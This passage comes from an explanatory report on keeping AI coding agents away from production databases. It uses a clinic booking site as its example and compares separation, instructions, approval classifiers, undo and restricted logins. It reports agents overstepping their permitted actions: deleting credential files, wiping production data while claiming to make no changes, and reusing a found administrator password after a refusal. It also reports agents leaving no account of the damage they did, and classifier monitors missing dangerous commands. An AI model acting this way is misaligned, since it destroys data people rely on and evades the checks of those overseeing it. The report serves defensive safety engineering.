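| `first`, `follow-up` or `home` | 37,100 | Yes |
| `Follow-up` | 2,700 | No |
| `FU` | 190 | No |
| `review` | 10 | No |

The conversion fails in production with an "invalid input value for enum" error. A difference in capitalization is enough to cause this. In an example from Database.Guide's *Create an ENUM Type in PostgreSQL*, PostgreSQL rejects `MEDIUM` because the list of shirt sizes has `medium` in lowercase. The failed command leaves the clinic's column as text with all its values intact, but the release can't go ahead.

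The clinic therefore needs a data migration, which changes rows, before the structural one:

`UPDATE appointments SET visit_type = 'follow-up' WHERE visit_type IN ('Follow-up', 'FU');`

That corrects 2,890 appointments. Somebody who knows the clinic has to decide how to classify the ten reviews, since a review could be a follow-up or a new patient's first visit. The website also has to change, because if the receptionist can still type `FU` after the cleanup, a new entry may make the conversion fail. The safest order is to replace the text box with a menu, correct the old values and then convert the column.

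Replit's comparison of structures can't produce that `UPDATE` command. The developer hadn't tried publishing the change, and a failed release seems more likely than broken data. In *Enum Error When Push* and *Having Issue with Enum in Neon Postgres*, people using the ordinary version of drizzle-kit report that PostgreSQL stopped the same kind of conversion. Replit uses an adapted version, which may behave differently, but it warns that changing a column's type can fail if existing values don't convert. The data would be in more danger if somebody responded to the failure by dropping and recreating the column.

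The developer could work within Replit's process by using expand and contract, as for a renamed column, but that takes several releases. Before the split, the agent could have done the whole conversion in one session, though on the only copy of the data.

### Releases that stop, and applications that have to move

When a migration fails, the developer may not be able to fix it. *Can't Deployments* describes an application that ran in development but couldn't go live because of a migration error, which it attributes to Replit. Another user had the same error and was stuck while Replit's support team investigated. These failures take up Replit's support time, and the customer can't release anything in the meantime.

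Moving an existing application to separate databases can also take technical skill. Replit's *Fix a published app using a shared database* covers older remixes that still depended on another application's database. If the data wasn't already in the application's own database panel, the owner had to export it with a command-line program, delete the old `DATABASE_URL` secret, import the data into the development database and publish again. Replit recommended a short maintenance window if people were still using the site. Some of Replit's customers chose it to avoid this kind of work, which is routine for a database administrator.

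Some customers had separated their databases early and then had to do more work. *How to get PRODUCTION database?* comes from a customer who built an application for work in July 2025, couldn't find a way to create a production database on Replit, and set one up with Neon. When they later wanted to move it to Replit, a reply pointed them to the checkbox that copies the development database. The customer noticed that this would put development data on the live site, and planned to test the process on a dummy project at the weekend.

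### Workarounds that join the databases again

In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a user asked to go back to a single database. They understood the reasons for having two but found the split "honestly a little annoying" while building quickly. Other users suggested two workarounds, both of which undo the protection.

One reply suggested putting the development database's address, user name and password in the production environment variables. The published application would then use the database that the agent can freely change. This is arguably worse than Replit's old arrangement, because the customer might still have a database labelled "Production" that looks safe but holds no live data. The workaround may not work with Replit's newer development databases, which accept connections only from inside the application.

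The other suggestion was to have the agent write a script that pushes development data to production. The user who suggested it said it worked with the older Neon databases. The script needs a login that can write to production, so if the agent runs it, the session fails the test for separation.

The script could also damage the data while working as intended. Both of the clinic's databases number appointments from 1, so appointment 9 is an invented booking in development and a real patient's booking in production. Depending on how the agent wrote it, the script might stop with an error, skip that row or replace the real booking with the invented one.

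The reply in *Database Sync after deployment* suggested a third method for people still testing, which was to delete the production database and publish again from development. It warned that this would destroy anything entered in production. This is reasonable for a prototype, but an owner who gets used to deleting the database may do it again after the first real patient has booked.

It isn't clear how many people followed any of this advice. Most who did probably wanted something fairly harmless, such as getting the therapists' working hours onto the live site. Replit could make the advice much less tempting by letting customers publish individual tables with their rows, and by refusing to overwrite existing rows.

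### Agents that lose track of the database

Separation can also confuse the agent, and the user then loses time. *The Replit Agent can't remember the database architecture* describes a project with development data on Helium and production data on Neon. The user had explained this to the agent repeatedly since October and documented it in `replit.md`, but the agent still gave advice that assumed both environments shared one database. It had been loading event data for Eugene into development, and none of it would have reached the live site when the user published.

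The author also describes an earlier day when the agent connected to the wrong production database. The author needed eight hours to convince the agent of its mistake and recover the right database, which contained "a lot of very expensive data".

The agent agreed when the author asked whether this was a bug, but that is weak evidence because the question was leading. The application's startup log is better evidence. According to the agent's reply, the Helium database's name appeared in the log, so the agent could have found the correct answer in the session without relying on its memory.

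In the Eugene case, separation limited the harm, because the agent's mistake left data missing from production but didn't overwrite any. Separation can't limit the harm this way when an agent has logins for several production databases. An easy precaution is for every script to print the database's address and stop if it isn't the expected one, so that neither the agent nor the user has to remember to check.

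### The case for limited production access

Some faults occur only in production, and an agent with no access to it may waste hours on a development copy that works perfectly. At the clinic, whoever is fixing the site bears this cost first, followed by the patients who can't book. Consider three faults:

- The search page crashes when the receptionist looks up a patient called O'Brien, because the code mishandles apostrophes. None of the invented patients has one.
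- A report that loads instantly with a few invented appointments takes a minute with 40,000 real ones.
- The site freezes at nine each morning, when many patients try to book at once and their requests wait for each other.

The agent can diagnose the first problem with read-only access, and the site's error log might be enough. A masked copy could hide the fault by replacing O'Brien with Smith. A masked copy works better for the slow report, because it has the same number of rows and lets the agent try new indexes. The timings may differ from the live server's, but a report that takes a minute should still be noticeably slow.

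A copy won't reproduce the morning freeze unless somebody also simulates the traffic. A read replica won't show it either, because the requests are waiting on the main server. The agent needs to see what that server is doing. PostgreSQL's built-in `pg_read_all_stats` role lets it view the server's activity without giving it permission to change any tables. The role also exposes the text of other users' queries, which may include patients' names.

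An agent can usually diagnose a fault without write access to production. Replit's customers already have much of this ability, since the agent can query a read replica for most applications.

Repairs are harder without write access. The agent can draft a correction for the owner to check and run, which may add only a few minutes during the day. If the site freezes while the owner is asleep, it could stay down until morning. The owner could give the agent a tool that can only restart the website. The session would then fail the test for separation, but only because of an action that at worst causes a short interruption. That seems a sensible exception for a business that can't have someone on call, and it's much safer than a general production login.

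### What a second database costs in money

Replit charges only for production databases and includes a free development database with every application, according to its *Publishing and Database Billing*. Customers would have to pay for a production database even without separation, so Replit bears the direct cost of the extra one.

Replit's *Cloud Aug 2026 Pricing Updates* lists production databases at $0.16 per hour of activity and $0.35 per gibibyte of storage per month. According to a later version of the notice, storage prices are falling, so the storage rate may now be lower. A database counts as active until five minutes after its last request. If patients and staff keep the clinic's database active for four hours a day, the activity charge for 30 days is $19.20. If a background program checks for unsent reminders every few minutes, the database never goes idle and the charge rises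 to $115.20.

Beginners may not be able to work out the cost in advance. In *Please explain*, a new user on the free plan had published a first application with a production database and, after reading Replit's documentation, still couldn't tell whether there would be a charge.

Customers who arrange their own databases pay for the second one themselves, though usually not much. The table uses Neon's prices from November 2026 and Supabase's from spring 2026, including those in *Manage Branching usage*.

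| Second database | Charge |
|---|---|
| Development branch on Neon's Launch plan | $0.106 per compute unit per hour, plus $0.35 per GB of changed data per month |
| More than ten Neon branches on that plan | An extra $1.50 per branch per month |
| Second Supabase project on the Pro plan | $10 per month for the smallest server |
| Supabase branch | $0.01344 per hour for the smallest server, or about $0.32 per day |

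A small Neon branch uses a quarter of a compute unit, so 40 hours of development in a month would cost $1.06 plus storage. A Supabase branch that runs for 30 days costs about $9.68, almost the same as a second project. Both companies have free plans that could cover the clinic's development database. Supabase's free plan allows two active projects, and the company suggests using one for development and one for production. But the plan pauses a project after a week of inactivity and doesn't include automatic backups, so the clinic should pay for production even if development is free.

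Narrower permissions can cost more than the database. Supabase includes read-only and project-specific access roles in its Team plan, which starts at $599 a month, compared with $25 for Pro. Those roles control who can manage projects, but anyone can create a read-only role inside PostgreSQL for free. The clinic's owner could avoid the Team plan by opening a second Supabase account just for development, in its own organisation on the free plan, and signing the agent in to that account.

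## How does separation compare with instructions, approvals and undo?

Separation takes work, so the clinic's owner might ask whether something easier would protect the data just as well. The owner could tell the agent to leave production alone and trust a well-behaved model to comply, approve each command before it runs, or undo mistakes afterward.

| Control | What enforces it | Which mistakes it stops | How it fails |
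|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and better models | The model | Those the model recognises | The model misjudges the situation |
| Approval | A person or a second model | Those the reviewer recognises | The reviewer approves out of habit, or can't see what the command will change |
| Undo | The database or hosting company | None, but it reverses many | Nobody notices in time, or the backup is gone too |
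| Separation | The service that checks the credential | Changes to production from a development session | A production credential gets into the session |

Suppose a company runs booking sites for hundreds of clinics, and its staff start 200 agent sessions a day. If one session in 10,000 contains a destructive mistake, the company can expect:

200 × 1/10,000 = 0.02 mistakes a day, or one every 50 days on average

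The error rate is only illustrative. A more careful model or a good reviewer would make mistakes rarer. Separation would leave them just as common, but they would affect a development database of invented patients.

At the same rate, a clinic owner who runs two sessions a day would go almost 14 years before a destructive mistake, so several years without one would be weak evidence that the owner's instructions work.

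### Instructions and better-behaved models

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents do more than a harmless request allows. They built 500 scenarios with traps. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing junk and a file called `.env.old`, which holds the only copy of the production credentials. Three of the four agent products they tested deleted that file.

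They also wrote 76 scenarios in two versions, one with a paragraph stating what the agent was allowed to do and one without. The table gives the share of runs in which Claude Code, using three models, overstepped.

| Model | With the limits stated | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

Stating the limits clearly helps, and the owner only has to write one paragraph. But two of the three models still overstepped, and even zero oversteps in 76 runs is consistent with a true rate of nearly 5%. The benefit may also be smaller in practice. When Qu and colleagues varied the wording, files and traps as well, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6.

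The software around the model mattered more than the choice of model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, an agent that tends to stop and ask before continuing. The researchers had turned off permission prompts, so these rates apply to agents working without approval. The automatic scoring was also somewhat harsh, since a person who rechecked 50 runs found that about a quarter of the flagged ones were fine.

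*SNARE* (2026) reports overstepping in 19.51% of 10,000 runs with four agents and five models. The runs were deliberately weighted toward the scenarios most likely to cause trouble, so the figure doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary work and shouldn't replace the one in 10,000 above.

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) includes one task with a code freeze like the one Lemkin declared on Replit. The agents had access to a made-up shop's production and staging data. The prompt announced the freeze, told the agent to change nothing and asked how many orders customers had cancelled. Four small open models did this 324 times across nine database systems, with each system's default access. No run lost any of the records the researchers had marked as protected.

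That is encouraging, but the agent only had to count orders and had no reason to change anything, whereas Lemkin's agent was building an application.

An agent can also cause damage by following instructions. In another task, the prompt named the five tables the shop's application used and told the agent to remove everything else. The list left out a backup copy of the orders. On PostgreSQL, MySQL and SQLite, agents with default access destroyed protected records in that copy in more than 80% of runs.

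AI companies also train models to be more careful. OpenAI's safety report on its coding model, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, lists avoiding data-destructive actions among its safety measures. According to the commentary *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, scores for avoiding these actions rose from 66% to 76% and then further across OpenAI's coding models. A model scoring 76% would still fail about a quarter of the tests, although such tests are probably much harder than an ordinary session.

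Better training helps least when the agent believes it is already following the rules. Wisp's agent wrote that it would run only non-modifying checks, then ran the Prisma command that wiped the production database. An instruction not to change anything would hardly have helped, because the agent thought it was already complying.

### Approval by people and by a second model

Claude Code traditionally asked the user before running most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so a high acceptance rate doesn't establish that users are careless. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they seem to read some requests much more closely than others.

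Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which it would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is good evidence of approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts because they have seen so many.

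The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than a clinic owner whose patients' records were at risk. Anthropic also used the results to argue for auto mode, in which a second model, called a classifier, reviews commands instead of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

At the company with 200 sessions a day, a reviewer who caught 13.6% of destructive mistakes would lengthen the average time between uncaught ones from 50 days to 58. A classifier that caught 89% would lengthen it to about 455 days.

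The classifier may do worse on real mistakes than on a planted command. In its earlier post, Anthropic reported testing it on 52 real actions in which employees' agents had gone too far. The classifier missed 17% of them, a rate that would mean one mistake every 294 days. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

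Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action that the user hadn't clearly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. In auto mode, the share was 2.4%. Users chose their own settings, so differences between users or their projects could explain part of the gap.

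Human reviewers and classifiers may both be unable to tell that a command affects production. A reviewer who reads only `npm run db:push` can't tell which database it will change, just as Grigorev didn't realise what `terraform destroy` would delete. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the commands' output. This prevents malicious text in the output from influencing the classifier, but if an earlier command revealed that a database address belongs to production, the classifier may not have that information.

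Adding a human reviewer after the classifier wouldn't have helped much in Anthropic's experiment. Of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, the testers had caught only 6. The two together would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89% for the classifier alone.

Approval works better for a few important decisions than for hundreds of small ones. The owner can reasonably read one migration before each release, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production. Separation makes this review easier because commands that can affect only the development database rarely need approval.

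### What undo can and can't restore

A soft delete is a deletion that the customer can reverse for a fixed period. Railway schedules the deletion of a storage volume for 48 hours after the request, and the customer can cancel it from the dashboard until then. Before the PocketOS deletion, this delay covered only dashboard deletions, and API deletions took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the delay to API deletions. According to Abdelwahab, it now also delays deleting the volume's backups.

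The 48 hours may not be enough. If an agent deletes the clinic's volume at six on a Friday evening, the period ends at six on Sunday, before the receptionist comes in on Monday. A soft delete of a volume also doesn't help if the agent runs `DELETE FROM appointments`, because that deletes the appointments without deleting the volume, so there is no volume deletion to cancel.

Point-in-time recovery can bring those rows back. The database system keeps a full copy of the data and a log of every later change. To recover, it loads the copy and replays the log, stopping just before the mistake.

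Kaya and colleagues tested this kind of recovery by running a fixed list of scripted mistakes, without a model. On PostgreSQL, 17 of the 21 mistakes permanently destroyed protected records when nobody had prepared a backup. With the backup method described in PostgreSQL's documentation, none did. Documented backups worked equally well on MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite. The test was fairly easy, because the researchers made each backup just before the mistake and nobody used the shop in between. On MySQL and MariaDB, restoring the shop's data did not remove a new administrator account that one of the mistakes had created.

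Somebody has to turn on recovery in advance. PostgreSQL doesn't archive its log by default. Replit warns that extending a production database's recovery period doesn't bring back history that wasn't kept.

Replit uses snapshots to undo development work. Plushcap's *Inside Replit's Snapshot Engine*, a summary of a Replit engineering post, explains that Replit keeps each project's files on a virtual disk that is backed by Google's cloud storage and can be copied almost instantly. Replit also keeps versions of the database that match those of the code. If the agent's new reminder feature breaks the development site, the owner can return the code and database to the same earlier moment. Restoring only the code could leave it referring to database columns that the agent had since renamed.

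Some damage remains even after a perfect restore.

| What the agent did | What remains after a restore |
|---|---|
| Sent patients' phone numbers to an outside service | The service still has them |
| Emailed 40 patients the wrong appointment time | The patients may still come at that time |
| Deleted Monday's appointments at nine, which nobody noticed until five | Bookings that patients made between nine and five disappear |
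| Deleted the backups along with the database | All the damage, because there is nothing to restore |

When Kaya and colleagues tested real agents with default access, 392 runs caused a permanent loss. In 215 of those runs, the agent destroyed only the backup copy that the researchers had stored next to the original orders. The original orders survived, but that backup could no longer be used to restore them if a later mistake destroyed them.

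PocketOS and DataTalks.Club got their data back because their hosting companies held copies that the customers' own credentials couldn't delete. Undo therefore also depends on a form of separation. If one credential can delete a database and its backups, a single mistake can remove both.

Undo also depends on somebody noticing the damage, and the agent may not mention it. In the same study, the agent left no usable account of its actions in at least a fifth of the runs that caused damage, usually because it reached its step limit before writing a report.

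### Experiments on restricting what an agent can do

The best-known results on restricting an agent's privileges concern attacks. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that checks every action an agent attempts against a list of rules. If the clinic's owner asks for a summary of this week's appointments, the rules might let the agent read the calendar but not send email.

A language model writes the rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A separate program that doesn't use a language model then checks whether each change would give the agent more permissions. Changes that reduce its permissions take effect automatically, but changes that expand them need approval.

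Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which simulated assistants handle tasks such as banking and travel while attackers hide instructions in the data. Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the assistants completed about as many of their ordinary tasks as before. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, again with little effect on ordinary tasks. To imitate a careless user, the researchers automatically approved every change that widened the rules.

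These benchmarks test malicious prompts, not ordinary mistakes. If the owner asks the agent to delete old test patients and it picks the wrong database, the rules may well allow the deletion because the task requires one. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that vague requests and mistaken approvals can leave an agent with too many permissions. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that the guarantees depend heavily on the rules being correct and complete.

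The study by Kaya and colleagues is closer to the clinic's problem, since most of its tasks involve no attacker. They compared each database system's default login with a restricted one that followed the vendor's advice. On PostgreSQL, the restricted login could add, change and delete rows, but it couldn't drop or empty whole tables. They tested each login in 432 runs.

| Result on PostgreSQL | Default login | Restricted login |
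|---|---|---|
| Runs with an attempted deletion or other destructive command | 253 | 254 |
| Runs that permanently lost protected records | 59 | 22 |
| Runs that lost original records, not only the backup copy | 21 | 21 |

The agents attempted destructive commands about equally often with either login, but PostgreSQL rejected some of those sent through the restricted one. The count of attempts includes some deletions and updates that the tasks asked for.

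The restricted login prevented more than half of the losses, but nearly all of the improvement came from protecting the backup copy. The number of runs that lost original records didn't change, because the restricted login could still delete rows. When PostgreSQL blocked a command to drop or empty a table, some agents deleted its rows with the next command. Eleven of the 21 losses with the default login came from the study's one malicious instruction, which the researchers had hidden in a support note.

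A restriction works much better when it blocks the command that causes the loss. On Valkey, a database that many websites use for temporary data, almost all the losses of original records came from commands that empty a whole database. The restricted login couldn't run those commands, and such losses fell from 48 to 0.

The restrictions reduced success on simple, safe tasks by at most 9 percentage points, though on three of the database systems the models did too poorly on these tasks for the researchers to measure a difference. The restricted login also blocked changes to table structure that users had legitimately requested.

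All six models were small enough to run on a laptop, so commercial coding agents may behave differently. The researchers make a database tool, which gives them some stake in the subject, but they registered their hypotheses in advance and published their records.

Neither study tests separation itself. Kaya and colleagues gave the agent one login for both staging and production. In one of their scripted mistakes, a cleanup meant for staging ran on the production data. Neither the restricted login nor a list of forbidden commands stopped it on any of the three systems where they tried both, because deleting rows was permitted. If the script had used a login that worked only for staging, it could not have deleted production rows.

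Their results also show that an agent that runs into a restriction may look for another credential, and that separation can fail if it finds one that works. The researchers had put an administrator's password in one of the shop's tables. In 106 runs with a restricted login, the agent saw this password in output, and in 24 of those runs it used the password, usually after the database had refused a command. Most of these agents were trying to make a change to table structure that the user had requested. In a separate task, agents tried to log in under other names, such as `admin`, in 127 of 288 runs, but every attempt failed.

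### Could undo or a better model be enough?

There is a good case for relying mainly on undo. In the Lemkin, PocketOS and DataTalks.Club incidents, recovery restored the data after the other protections had failed. Undo can also reverse mistakes that separation doesn't prevent, such as a published migration that deletes the clinic's 800 phone numbers.

With undo, the owner also doesn't have to anticipate the mistake. If restoring the database takes ten minutes and the clinic loses two bookings, that might be better than maintaining two databases for years. Abdelwahab writes that Railway wants every action to be reversible, which would let agents work quickly without much risk of permanent loss.

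But undo can't reverse a disclosure, and recovery can take much longer than ten minutes. DataTalks.Club waited 24 hours. At one mistake every 50 days, the company in the calculation would face a wait like that about seven times a year.

The case for a better model is that permissions allow or block sensible and foolish changes alike. A sufficiently capable agent would notice that a connection string points to production, make a backup before changing anything, and write a migration that keeps the phone numbers. It could also safely repair the live site at night, which separation prevents.

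More capable models may well make fewer mistakes, but people will probably also give them more work. If the error rate falls to one in 100,000 sessions while the company grows from 200 sessions a day to 2,000, it will still average one mistake every 50 days.

Greater capability also doesn't guarantee fewer losses. In a small comparison by Kaya and colleagues, models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters caused permanent losses in 12.0%, 10.8% and 12.7% of runs, even though the largest was noticeably better at using some of the databases. All three are small by current standards, so the comparison is weak evidence about the best models.

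*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent can't misuse a credential that nobody gave it, however capable it is. This holds as long as the agent can't find or create another credential, and a more capable agent may be better at finding one.

The owner can combine these controls, which can help a lot because they fail for different reasons. Suppose the company separates its databases, but one session in 20 still contains a production credential by accident, and a classifier blocks 89% of destructive commands.

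| Controls | Average time between destructive mistakes in production |
|---|---|
| None | 50 days |
| Separation, with one session in 20 misconfigured | 1,000 days |
| The same separation and the classifier | About 9,100 days, or 25 years |

A backup could then repair most of what gets through.

These figures depend on the failures being independent, which is an optimistic assumption. An agent that keeps getting access errors is more likely to search for credentials, so it may find a forgotten password in the sessions that are already going badly. If that password is for the whole hosting account, the agent may also be able to delete the backups, and then separation and undo fail together. The owner can prevent this by keeping a copy of the backups with a different company, under a login that no agent session uses.
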